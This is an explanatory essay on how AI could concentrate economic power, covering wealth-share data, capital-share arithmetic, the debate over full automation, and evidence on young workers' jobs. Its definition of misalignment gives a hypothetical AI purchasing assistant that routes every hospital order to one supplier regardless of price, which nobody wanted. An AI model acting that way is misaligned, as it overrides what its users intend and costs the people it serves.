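# How AI could concentrate economic power: tracing the causes and weighing each link

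## What concentrated economic power means and how it is measured

Economic power is concentrated when a few people, firms or countries own or control so much wealth that others cannot easily bargain with, compete with or tax them. American politicians responded to the railway and oil fortunes of the late nineteenth century with antitrust law and, some decades later, steeply progressive taxes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this concern in a new form, because software that does much of the world's paid work could shift income from people who work for a living to those who own the software, the computers and the companies.

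*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes the general case that AI could concentrate power. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who had to be persuaded to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. An owner of sufficiently capable AI would need far fewer. The profile also lists reasons why power might stay spread out, including that AI may turn out weaker than expected, competitors may keep up, and governments may redistribute the gains. The dispute is therefore largely about how large these effects would be and how likely they are, and nobody can estimate either without first defining what counts as concentrated power.

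### Economic power and its neighbours

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as one party's ability to get another to do something it would not otherwise do. Wealth gives that ability. For example, a rich buyer can wait until a poor seller accepts a lower price, and a rich firm can sell at a loss until its rival closes.

Income inequality concerns what people receive in a year, while economic power mostly comes from what they own. A surgeon who earns $600,000 a year and spends all of it lives comfortably but has little power over others. Wealth is also more concentrated than income. Worldwide, the richest tenth receive 53% of income but own three-quarters of all wealth, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *World Inequality Report 2026*, a digest of the report of that name. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of the report gives the same figure for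 wealth. The two kinds of inequality can also move in opposite directions. 80,000 Hours notes that global income inequality is falling, while American wealth has become more concentrated.

Wealth inequality is a closer measure of concentrated economic power, but wealth statistics add up fortunes whether or not their owners could ever act together. The richest 1% of American households number about 1.4 million, and CT Mirror (2026) puts the threshold for joining them at about $12 million. Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich* describes the typical member of even the top 0.1% as someone like an heir or the owner of several car dealerships. A dealership owner with $60 million can get her way in a county but hardly beyond it.

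Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above costs without losing its customers to a rival. The only pharmacy in a remote town has a lot of market power but may be worth very little. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, and a senior police official may have a lot of it on a modest salary. Wealth can buy some political power, which is why 80,000 Hours treats economic forces as one of three routes to a world in which a handful of people make every important decision. The other two in its profile are seizures of power with the help of AI and interference with the public's ability to understand events.

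### Four causes and the routes that start from them

Capability means what AI systems can do, and at what cost, compared with people. When an accountancy practice replaces six bookkeepers with a software subscription, some of the money that paid their salaries becomes profit for the partners, some becomes revenue for the software firm, and some may reach clients as lower fees. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, a hospital might tell an AI purchasing assistant to cut delays, and the assistant might then send every order to the one large supplier that answers fastest, whatever the price, which nobody at the hospital wanted.

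Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to take, deceive, collude or coerce. For example, a city's landlords might feed their rents into a shared pricing program so that none of them undercuts the rest. Transition turbulence covers the job losses, market crashes, bankruptcies and emergency measures that may come with rapid AI adoption. If a call centre closes, for instance, its former staff might sell their shares and then their houses to pay the bills, and a buyer with cash could get both cheaply.

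A link is one step from a cause to its effect, and its strength is how much the cause changes the chance or size of that effect. Suppose cheap AI raises the chance of a large fall in wages in some industry from 10% to 40%. The strength of that link would be 30 percentage points. A pathway is a sequence of links from one of the four causes to concentrated economic power. The wage link alone is not a pathway, because lower wages enrich a few people only if a few people own the firms that save the money. Share ownership is therefore a moderator, a condition that makes a link stronger or weaker, and so is tax law.

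Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, bases his argument almost entirely on moderators. He imagines AI arriving in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had a strongly progressive tax code and robust antitrust policy, and thinks it very likely that the damage would have been contained. This thought experiment indicates the direction of the moderators' effect but not its size. Krugman also allows that the AI shock could itself provoke a pushback against the very rich, which would change the moderators while AI was still concentrating economic power.

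| Cause | Intermediate steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | AI takes over paid work → income moves from wages to owners → owners reinvest it | The already wealthy own a larger share |
| More capable AI | One developer or country pulls ahead → its AI speeds up its own AI research → rivals cannot catch up | One firm or country outweighs the others |
| Misaligned AI | Systems act against their users' interests → smaller firms cannot absorb the losses → customers move to a few large providers | A few firms own most of the industry |
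| Misuse | Fraud, collusion or coercion with AI → money moves to the perpetrators, or governments restrict access to the best systems | Perpetrators or licence-holders gain |
| Transition turbulence | Job losses and crashes → forced sales → buyers with cash take over the assets | Ownership passes to fewer hands |

Any link shown by an arrow in the table can fail to hold, and some can work in the opposite direction. 80,000 Hours gives the example of misalignment, which could lead people to distrust AI systems and deploy fewer of them, shrinking the economic effect. It could also make anyone planning to seize power with AI hesitate to rely on a tool that could act against its user.

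### Choosing what to measure

At least five quantities could be used to measure whether economic power is becoming more concentrated. The most direct is a top wealth share, the fraction of all household wealth that belongs to a group such as the richest 1%. Statisticians publish it regularly, but it does not distinguish a million unconnected millionaires from one trillionaire if their total wealth is the same. Most versions also leave out claims on state pensions, which matter a great deal to households with little other wealth.

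National income is divided between the labour share, which is paid for work, and the capital share, which is paid to owners of assets. The American labour share is commonly put at about 55%, which leaves 45% for capital, though the split depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed, whose earnings are part wage and part profit. If AI replaces workers, the capital share should rise early, well before owners have had time to accumulate the proceeds. But the capital share doesn't show who owns the assets. If every household held the same amount of stock, the capital share could rise to 80% and wealth would be as evenly spread as before.

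A firm's market share has the opposite defect, since it identifies the owner but is a poor measure of the amount. It also depends on how one defines the market. An imaginary company with 60% of the sales of AI coding assistants might have 3% of all software sales.

Voting control comes closer to power in the everyday sense, because some companies issue shares with unequal votes. If a founder owns 12 of a firm's 100 shares, and hers carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, she has 120 of the 208 votes, or 58%, with only 12% of the shares. Meta and Alphabet both have share classes like this. Wealth statistics count her stake but not her votes. They also miss the reverse case, in which millions of savers own an index fund's assets but the fund's manager casts the votes. Voting control is hard to use as a general measure, though, because no official body adds it up across an economy.

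A natural measure of a country's economic power is its share of world output. 80,000 Hours states that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%. The first claim is only roughly true. At market exchange rates, the United States' share is about a quarter, and slightly more in some years. Adjusted for local purchasing power, its share is much smaller and China's is larger. A national total also doesn't show who in the country gets the income or how much of it belongs to foreign shareholders.

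Top wealth shares are the best main measure, mostly because they have a long and frequent record to compare changes against. The capital share is useful as an early warning. Output shares are needed for the extreme case of a single dominant firm or country, which a ranking of households within one nation cannot show.

### Current shares of wealth

The main official series for the United States is the Distributional Financial Accounts, which the Federal Reserve has published quarterly with data going back to 1989. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth, the next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. The share held by the top 1% is the highest in the series and exceeds the 31.1% held by the entire bottom 90%. In the third quarter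 of 2025, the top 1% still owned slightly less than the bottom 90%, according to The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*.

The top 1% held 22.5% of household wealth in 1990, CT Mirror reports. Their share has grown by ten points in about 36 years, or a little over a quarter of a point a year. It has grown faster recently, by about one point a year since the third quarter of 2024, when it stood at 30.8% according to *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Total household wealth is nearly $186 trillion, so one point is worth about $1.9 trillion.

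Much of the recent shift in wealth has been at the very top. The top 0.1%, some 137,000 households, hold 15% of the nation's wealth, an average of about $204 million each. In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, Osmonbekov (2026) calculates from the Fed's data that this average is 7.7 times that of the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. Stocks and mutual funds are fairly clearly the cause. Mint attributes to them about $10 trillion of the $14.5 trillion that the top 0.1% have gained since the end of 2019. Moritz Kuhn, a University of Mannheim economist quoted in The Straits Times, describes inequality as "a race between the housing market and the stock market", and households in the middle have most of their wealth in their homes.

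Wealth shares can change quickly. Beren notes that the bottom half's share peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash, because families with large mortgages lose all their home equity when house prices drop by a fraction. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the present split among the rich looks to him like the result of particular economic shocks rather than deep structural change. If he is right, projecting the last two years' trend forward would be a mistake.

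Global figures are rougher and show more extreme concentration. The bottom half of humanity holds 2% of wealth, and the World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much, or about 6% of the total. Between countries, UBS's *Understanding the forces shaping wealth today* places 35.7% of the world's personal wealth in the United States and more than half in the United States and China together. It draws on the bank's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, which covers 56 markets with an estimated 92% or more of world wealth. The US share of wealth is well above its share of output, so the choice of measure affects how close the country appears to be to dominance.

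### Why estimates of the same share differ

Nobody observes the wealth of every household, so the Federal Reserve estimates how wealth is distributed. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes the method. Staff start with the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks a representative sample of households about their assets and debts every three years, and adjust its categories to match the national balance sheet. They interpolate between surveys and forecast beyond the latest one. Finally, they multiply the national total for each type of asset by each group's estimated share of it.

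A quarterly figure for 2026 is partly a forecast, because the Fed's most detailed data still date from 2022, according to Mint. That was the year ChatGPT came out. Later figures also change after publication. In mid-June 2026, CT Mirror put the top 1%'s total at $55.9 trillion for the end of 2025. Two days later the Fed updated its series, and FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* showed $55.4 trillion for the same quarter. The difference is most likely due to a revision and equals about 0.3 percentage points of the national total.

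The best-known alternative for the United States comes from the World Inequality Database, whose estimates use tax records and go back to 1913, according to the chart website *Who owns America's wealth*. Tax forms record income and mostly omit wealth, so researchers have to infer wealth from income. If someone reports $40,000 in dividends and the researcher assumes that shares pay 2% a year, the estimate is $2 million in shares. If the researcher assumes 4%, it is $1 million. Small differences in assumed returns therefore produce large differences in estimated wealth at the top, where such income is concentrated. Researchers also disagree about whether to count households or individual adults, and about how to value pension rights.

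The choice of data series can change whether a result is positive or negative. In the Fed's figures, the bottom half's share of wealth fell below 1% after the housing crash but stayed positive. In the long-run charts on *Who owns America's wealth*, it was negative from 2007 to 2017, which means the poorer half owed more than it owned.

Historical comparisons also depend on which group is measured. The Straits Times reports academic estimates suggesting that the top 1% of Americans last held so large a share in the mid-1940s. Krugman writes that concentration at the top is now far greater than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, but his essay focuses on the richest 0.0002%, fewer than 300 households. The two comparisons may differ partly because they cover different groups. A claim about "the rich" is nearly useless for tracking a trend unless it gives a percentile and a source.

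### AI fortunes and paper valuations

Elon Musk has the largest fortune with a substantial stake in AI. According to The Straits Times, it stood at $668 billion at the turn of 2026, almost five times its level at the end of 2022. That is about a sixth of what the bottom half of American households own, and roughly 0.4% of all American household wealth. His rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has since listed on the stock market, and CT Mirror reported in June 2026 that the listing had made him richer. The world's 500 richest people added more than $2 trillion to their combined wealth in 2025, bringing it to nearly $12 trillion.

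It is hard to tell how much of this wealth comes from AI. Musk's fortune includes stakes in car, rocket and satellite businesses. Osmonbekov attributes the recent record highs in share prices largely to AI and technology stocks, but the Fed's series cannot show who owns those stocks because, as Zwick points out, its method assumes that every wealth group holds the same mix of shares. The totals do include unlisted AI developers, since the corporate equities category covers privately held corporations, according to the Federal Reserve's *DFA* announcements page. But if founders, early staff and venture investors own most of an AI developer, the method still spreads its value across households as if it were owned in the same proportions as other shares, so the official figure for the top group's share of wealth would be too low.

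Valuations need to be read with care because they can rest on the price of a small share sale. A hypothetical AI developer with 1 billion shares sells 20 million new ones to an investor at $500 each, raising $10 billion. Newspapers multiply $500 by all 1.02 billion shares and report that the company is worth $510 billion, and a founder with 200 million shares enters the rich lists at $100 billion. Yet one optimistic buyer set that price by purchasing only 2% of the company. Such buyers often get extra rights, such as the right to recover their money first if the company fails, so the price they pay overstates what an ordinary share is worth. If the next sale takes place at $300, the founder's estimated wealth falls by $40 billion, though the company may have the same customers and products as before.

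A stock-market listing makes a company's valuation more reliable because the price reflects the opinions of thousands of buyers instead of one. It still exaggerates what the founder could spend. If her shares are valued at $100 billion, she could not turn them into that much cash, because trying to sell them all would push the price down and she would owe tax on the gain. The valuation can also understate what she controls, since she can borrow against the shares, buy other companies with them and vote them at meetings without selling any.

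### Three outcome levels

Share prices move top wealth shares so strongly that any threshold has to allow for them. The Fed's figures permit a rough calculation. The top 1% own about $60.5 trillion in all, of which $32.9 trillion is in stocks and mutual funds. According to Beren, that is about 51% of all such holdings, so American households together own about $64.5 trillion of them. If share prices rise by a fraction g and nothing else changes, the top 1% share becomes

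(60.5 + 32.9g) / (186 + 64.5g).

A 20% rise in stock prices, about the American market's gain in the year to June 2026, lifts the top 1%'s share of wealth from 32.5% to 33.7%. A doubling lifts it to 37.3%. A 40% crash cuts it to 29.6%, so market turmoil can reduce measured concentration at first, whatever happens to ownership afterwards. Rising prices alone can never push the share past 51%, the portion of stocks that the top 1% own. To go further, the top 1% would have to buy assets from everyone else, save much more than everyone else, or own a larger proportion of the winning companies than of stocks in general.

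These numbers suggest where to put the thresholds, which remain a matter of convention.

| Level | Threshold | Reading in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rise | Top 1% of US households hold at least 37.5% of wealth for three years running | 32.5% |
| Severe rise | Top 1% of US households hold at least 50% of wealth for three years running | 32.5% |
| One firm or country outweighs all others | It earns more than half of world output | Largest country about a quarter; largest company under 1% |

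The moderate level is five points above today. Reaching it would take about 18 years at the average pace since 1990, or about five at the pace of the last two years. The three-year condition excludes brief stock-market booms. A rise of this size need not make anyone poorer, and some scholars doubt that it would matter much in itself. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy, whom The Straits Times also quotes, argues for pursuing living standards, democracy and health directly instead of through lower inequality. The severe level is harder to dismiss because rising share prices alone could hardly produce it, so reaching it would mean that ownership had become more concentrated.

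The extreme level is based on what 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", in which one company or country becomes much richer than everyone else combined. To reach half of world output, a country with a quarter of it would have to triple in size relative to everyone else, and a company with 1% would have to grow 99-fold. A company's output has to be measured as value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms), because otherwise the same dollar is counted several times. 80,000 Hours calls the route speculative and lists complications that make it less likely.

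A pathway need not pass through these levels in order. For example, the United States could come to produce most of the world's output while its citizens shared the proceeds widely. The American top 1% share would then fall even as the rest of the world lost nearly all its bargaining power.

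## Estimating how far AI moves income from workers to owners

More capable AI can enrich owners at workers' expense only if income shifts from wages to profits, rents and interest. The capital share directly measures this shift. Economists broadly agree on the arithmetic of the shift but disagree about how easily AI will replace people, which nobody can observe yet.

### Displacement, new tasks and scarce labour

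In an imaginary economy of 100 tasks, buyers spend $1 on each. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60%. If machines then take over 15 of the human tasks, which economists call displacement, the labour share drops to 45%. New tasks can have the opposite effect. If ten appear that only people can do, such as auditing the machines' output, people earn $55 out of $110 and the labour share rises to 50%.

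Workers can also gain without any new tasks, because the work that machines can't do stays scarce. Suppose the 55 machine tasks become so cheap that buyers spend only 50 cents on each. This can happen when buyers need only a limited amount of the work, as with form letters. Workers doing the 45 human tasks then receive $45 out of $72.50, or 62%, which is more than before displacement. But if low prices lead buyers to purchase so much machine work that they spend $2 on each machine task, the labour share falls to 29%.

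In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use "the Baumol effect" for cases where labour gains because it is scarce, and "the Jevons paradox" for cases where most spending goes to machine work. They argue that the Baumol effect has protected workers so far and that sufficiently advanced AI will end it.

### The substitution formula

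In a whole economy, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how strongly firms respond to relative prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, s is 2. Suppose there are only two inputs, labour and capital, where capital means everything else that is productive, such as buildings, computers and robots. If s is constant and competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then

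capital share / labour share = constant × (capital per worker)^((s − 1)/s).

Ten times as much capital means ten times as many units earning a return, but each unit becomes less valuable relative to an hour of work, by a factor of ten to the power 1/s. The net exponent is therefore 1 − 1/s, or (s − 1)/s. Accumulation raises the capital share when this exponent is positive, which requires s above 1, and shrinks it when s is below 1.

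Start from a capital share of 40% and a labour share of 60%, a ratio of 2/3, and let capital per worker rise tenfold while technology stays fixed. At s = 2 the exponent is one half, and the square root of 10 is about 3.16. The ratio becomes 2.11, which means a capital share of 68%. At s = 1 nothing changes. At s = 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to a tenth of its old value, and the capital share drops to about 6%. The same assumptions also give output and wages:

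| s | Capital share after the tenfold rise | Output per worker | Wage | Capital per worker needed for a 90% capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | None: accumulation lowers the share |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | None: the share never moves |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 182 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 4.6 times | Unchanged | 13.5 times |

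At s = 2, the labour share falls from 60% to 32% but wages nearly double, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. At s = 0.5, owners as a group have ten times the capital but earn about a quarter of their former income. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes nearly worthless and everyone else benefits.

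"Technology fixed" is a strong condition, because automation is itself a change in technology. When machines take over tasks, the constant in the formula rises. If AI doubled the constant, the capital share would rise from 40% to 57% even without any additional machines. AI could also raise s, which would change how later capital accumulation affects the share.

### Past estimates of s

Most estimates of s are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which robustly finds that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the United States. They also cite direct estimates for firms and industries by Oberfield and Raval, and a comparison by Bentolila and Saint-Paul, in which technologically advanced countries with more capital per worker tended to have smaller capital shares. The long record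 is also consistent with this, since the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of modern history, which would be surprising if accumulation steadily pushed it up.

The direction of invention is indirect evidence of how far AI moves income from workers to owners. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour. But if an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

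The French economist Thomas Piketty, the best-known dissenter, argued in 2013 that s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, has long been above 1. He cited the mid-twentieth century, when Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since and capital's share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, and that Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and the price of capital goods.

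An s below 1 hasn't kept the labour share from falling, however. The capital share of American nonfarm business has lately reached 44%. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) cites a study by Joachim Hubmer of 362 kinds of goods that helps explain why. Capital goods had become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households spent a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Both trends should have supported the labour share, but new technology outweighed them by creating more uses for capital, which raised the constant in the formula. Past estimates of s are also based on machines that needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that don't.

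### The argument for a capital share near 100%

Trammell and Patel's claim is conditional on "full automation", which they define as a state in which capital is abundant and it is technically possible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People may still work under this definition, and even earn very high wages.

On this argument, extra capital has always brought diminishing returns because there were too few people to use it. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. If robots can use the extra capital instead, it stays useful. Robots can then build more robots without any matching growth in population, and their owners' income can outgrow all wages combined. The labour share tends to zero because total income has grown so much, even if each worker earns as much as before.

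This could take decades or centuries, depending on how fast capital accumulates. At s = 2, a 90% capital share requires 182 times today's capital per worker. That would take about 176 years if capital per worker grew 3% a year, and about 20 years at 30%. Both rates are assumptions, and 30% would require something like robot factories that build more robot factories. For the starting date, Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' median forecast for the automation of all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. AI systems were far weaker in 2023 than they are today.

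In most formal models, automation moves income from workers to owners. Trammell lists six well-known models of automation and growth, and in all of them the labour share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. In Bond and Kremens (2023), *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, machines eventually take over all tasks, but the owners of capital end up with all national income only if a further condition holds.

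### Albrecht's reply

Capital's share of income can rise for a long time and then stop. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labour and push capital's share up to 70% or 80%. He disputes the further claim that it will reach 100%, which he thinks can happen only if labour becomes worthless or capital accumulates without limit.

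He believes that labour becomes worthless only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes (s is infinite), in which case firms would drop human workers entirely as soon as robots were 1% cheaper. Even then, wages would go to zero only if the cost of the robot's work did. In the last row of the table above, where s is infinite, the wage is unchanged because a worker still adds as much to output as before. A worker whom a robot undercuts by 1% can also accept a 1% lower wage.

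Unlimited accumulation is the more serious possibility, and Albrecht's objection to it is quantitative. People invest only if capital earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. He calls this minimum return the hurdle rate. If the return on the next machine falls to the hurdle rate, accumulation stops.

An example with invented returns shows how this can happen even at s = 2. Suppose AI has just raised capital's yearly return to 12%, capital loses 5% of its value a year, and savers want 3% for waiting, so that the hurdle is 8%. With the 40/60 split as the starting point and capital per worker at k times its initial level, the formula implies

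return = 12% × (0.4 + 0.6/√k).

The return reaches 8% when k is about 5. Investment then only replaces worn-out capital, and the capital share stays at 60%. This is Albrecht's middle scenario, in which capital takes perhaps 50% to 70% of income and wages still matter.

The same expression also covers Trammell and Patel's scenario. However large k becomes, the return never falls below 40% of its starting value. A starting return above 20% would therefore stay above the 8% hurdle forever, and the capital share would approach 100%. Albrecht thinks the hurdle would be much higher because AI hardware goes out of date so quickly, and suggests that advanced chips might lose 30% of their value a year. Adding 3% for waiting gives a hurdle of 33%, so the starting return would have to exceed 82.5% to stay above it. Robots that could produce new robots worth their own cost within a year would exceed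 even that, but no existing industry has a return close to it.

Trammell and Patel already allow for fast depreciation, citing the same 30% figure for graphics chips, and their essay expects returns many times higher than 5% under full automation. The obsolescence argument also has a weakness. A chip loses value quickly because next year's chip does more for the same money. While this progress continues, each dollar invested buys more productive capital, so the return rises along with the hurdle. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and the hurdle falls. Albrecht acknowledges that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. A permanent 33% hurdle with no productivity growth is the least likely combination.

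Diminishing returns could still come from something other than labour, such as land or energy. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income goes to natural resources today. They expect that share to stay low for a long time, although it would eventually rise if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. But a shortage of land would send income to landowners, so this limit on accumulation would do little to help people who live on wages.

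In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi sees little point in asking how easily capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has already replaced labour completely. He considers Trammell and Patel's conclusion obvious given their premises, but he rejects several of those premises, including that people would still own the capital.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both expect a capital share far outside the historical range if AI raises s well above 1. Whether the share settles at 70% or keeps rising depends on how fast automated industry can reproduce itself, and there is no evidence on that yet.

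### Work that buyers want people to do

A better defence of the labour share starts from what people want to buy. Some goods are worth having partly because a person provides them, such as a concert, a football match or perhaps a priest's blessing. Trammell calls these human-intrinsic goods, and he constructs the case against his own position with a simple measure of consumer satisfaction:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

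where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human goods only one. But consumers get tired of machine goods as they pile up, and their prices fall in line with the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. If L stays at 1, human work receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Even a weak taste for human work can thus bring the labour share close to 100%.

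Trammell thinks this won't happen, for three reasons. Labour would have to compete for spending with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Each side in a war or lawsuit wants more than its opponent has, so neither would tire of machine goods. Human entertainment also takes time to consume, and Trammell notes that he would pay not to watch most films. If machine entertainment became good enough, people would do better to spend that time on it.

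Trammell's main argument is that inventors keep raising the limit on how much satisfaction people can get from what they buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on songs because they can buy newer goods such as cars and telephones. He also cites Coca-Cola, whose original drink had over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today. The supply of soda grew enormously, but the growth came from hundreds of different drinks rather than from one rival.

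These analogies make it plausible that the labour share will fall, but not that it will reach zero. After more than eighty years of competition, one drink still has a sizeable part of its market. Human-intrinsic work is also a small part of the economy to begin with. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of GDP. Trammell concedes that the labour share could settle at a few per cent, or stay higher only because of what a few star performers earn, and that neither outcome would much change the consequences for the concentration of power.

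### Jobs for young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment so far comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms present in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

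Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. This pattern is the strongest reason to suspect that AI caused the decline, though the study explicitly makes no causal claim.

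The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. They study 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimate each effect separately, a two-standard-deviation difference in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimate both together, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero. Remote work may reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly, so firms prefer people who already know the job.

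The timing also supports this explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter forklightning, reports that the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, and that recent graduates' position had been worsening relative to other workers since early 2021.

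Research on graduates' unemployment points to a similar conclusion. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that links the rise in graduates' unemployment to remote work and finds that AI does not explain it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over the last three years among young people without degrees, who are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) covers work by the economist Joshua Mask, who finds lower pay for new workers in remote-work occupations but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

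Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms in the data since 2018, and the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in employment growth | Approximate 95% range |
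|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, and education explains about half. The education result is hard to interpret because AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect. The results also differ because Lambert and Schindler measure who gets hired, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count who has a job and use data that run half a year longer. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, but it is a weaker explanation for why the gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

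### From missing jobs to national income

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have moved very little income so far. People aged 22 to 25 are under 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. A 19% shortfall in those jobs is at most about 1.1% of all employment. If these workers earn 60% of average pay and find no other work, and all their former wages go to owners, the transfer is about 0.36% of national income, given a labour share of 55%.

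Inferring s from such data would be a mistake. A comparison between exposed and unexposed occupations leaves out whatever affects both, including any extra demand for workers that cheaper AI services create elsewhere. The formula also describes the economy after firms have rebuilt their operations around AI and inventors have filled it with new products, and three and a half years is too short for either. Finally, employment doesn't reliably track the labour share. A law firm that hires fewer juniors and pays its senior lawyers more may spend as much on wages as before, while in the s = 2 example the labour share falls by nearly half even though everyone keeps a job.

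### Data-centre investment and the demand for labour

The investment needed to build AI can lower the demand for labour before AI replaces any workers. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and warned that this spending was drawing capital away from manufacturing and other sectors.

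Krugman similarly argues that data centres use vast amounts of capital but employ far fewer people than factories, office buildings or distribution centres built with the same money. If data centres displace those investments, total demand for labour falls. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The two-input formula cannot represent this effect because it treats all capital as alike.

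The size of the effect depends on how much other investment data centres displace. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, points out that AI investment also creates demand for components, construction materials and workers. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion of factories provides 1,000 permanent jobs and $1 billion of data centres provides 100. If every dollar of data centres displaces a dollar of factories, each $1 billion of data centres causes a net loss of 900 jobs. If it displaces half a dollar, the net loss is 400, and at ten cents there is none. In a slump, when savings and construction workers are idle, displacement could be low enough for data centres to add jobs. Displacement is likely to be much higher when builders, electricity and credit are scarce.

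## Working out who owns the capital that gains

How much a rising capital share enriches any group depends on how much of the capital it owns, as a simple identity shows:

group's share of income = labour share × its part of labour income + capital share × its part of capital income.

For illustration, we assume that the top 1% receive 10% of all labour income and 45% of all capital income. When the capital share is 40%, they get 6% of national income from work (10% of 60%) and 18% from capital (45% of 40%), or 24% in total. The other rows of the table raise the capital share to 70% and vary who owns the capital.

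| Capital share | Top 1%'s part of capital income | Their income from work | Their income from capital | Their share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 6% | 18% | 24% |
| 70% | 45% | 3% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| 70% | 60% | 3% | 42% | 45% |
| 70% | 30% | 3% | 21% | 24% |

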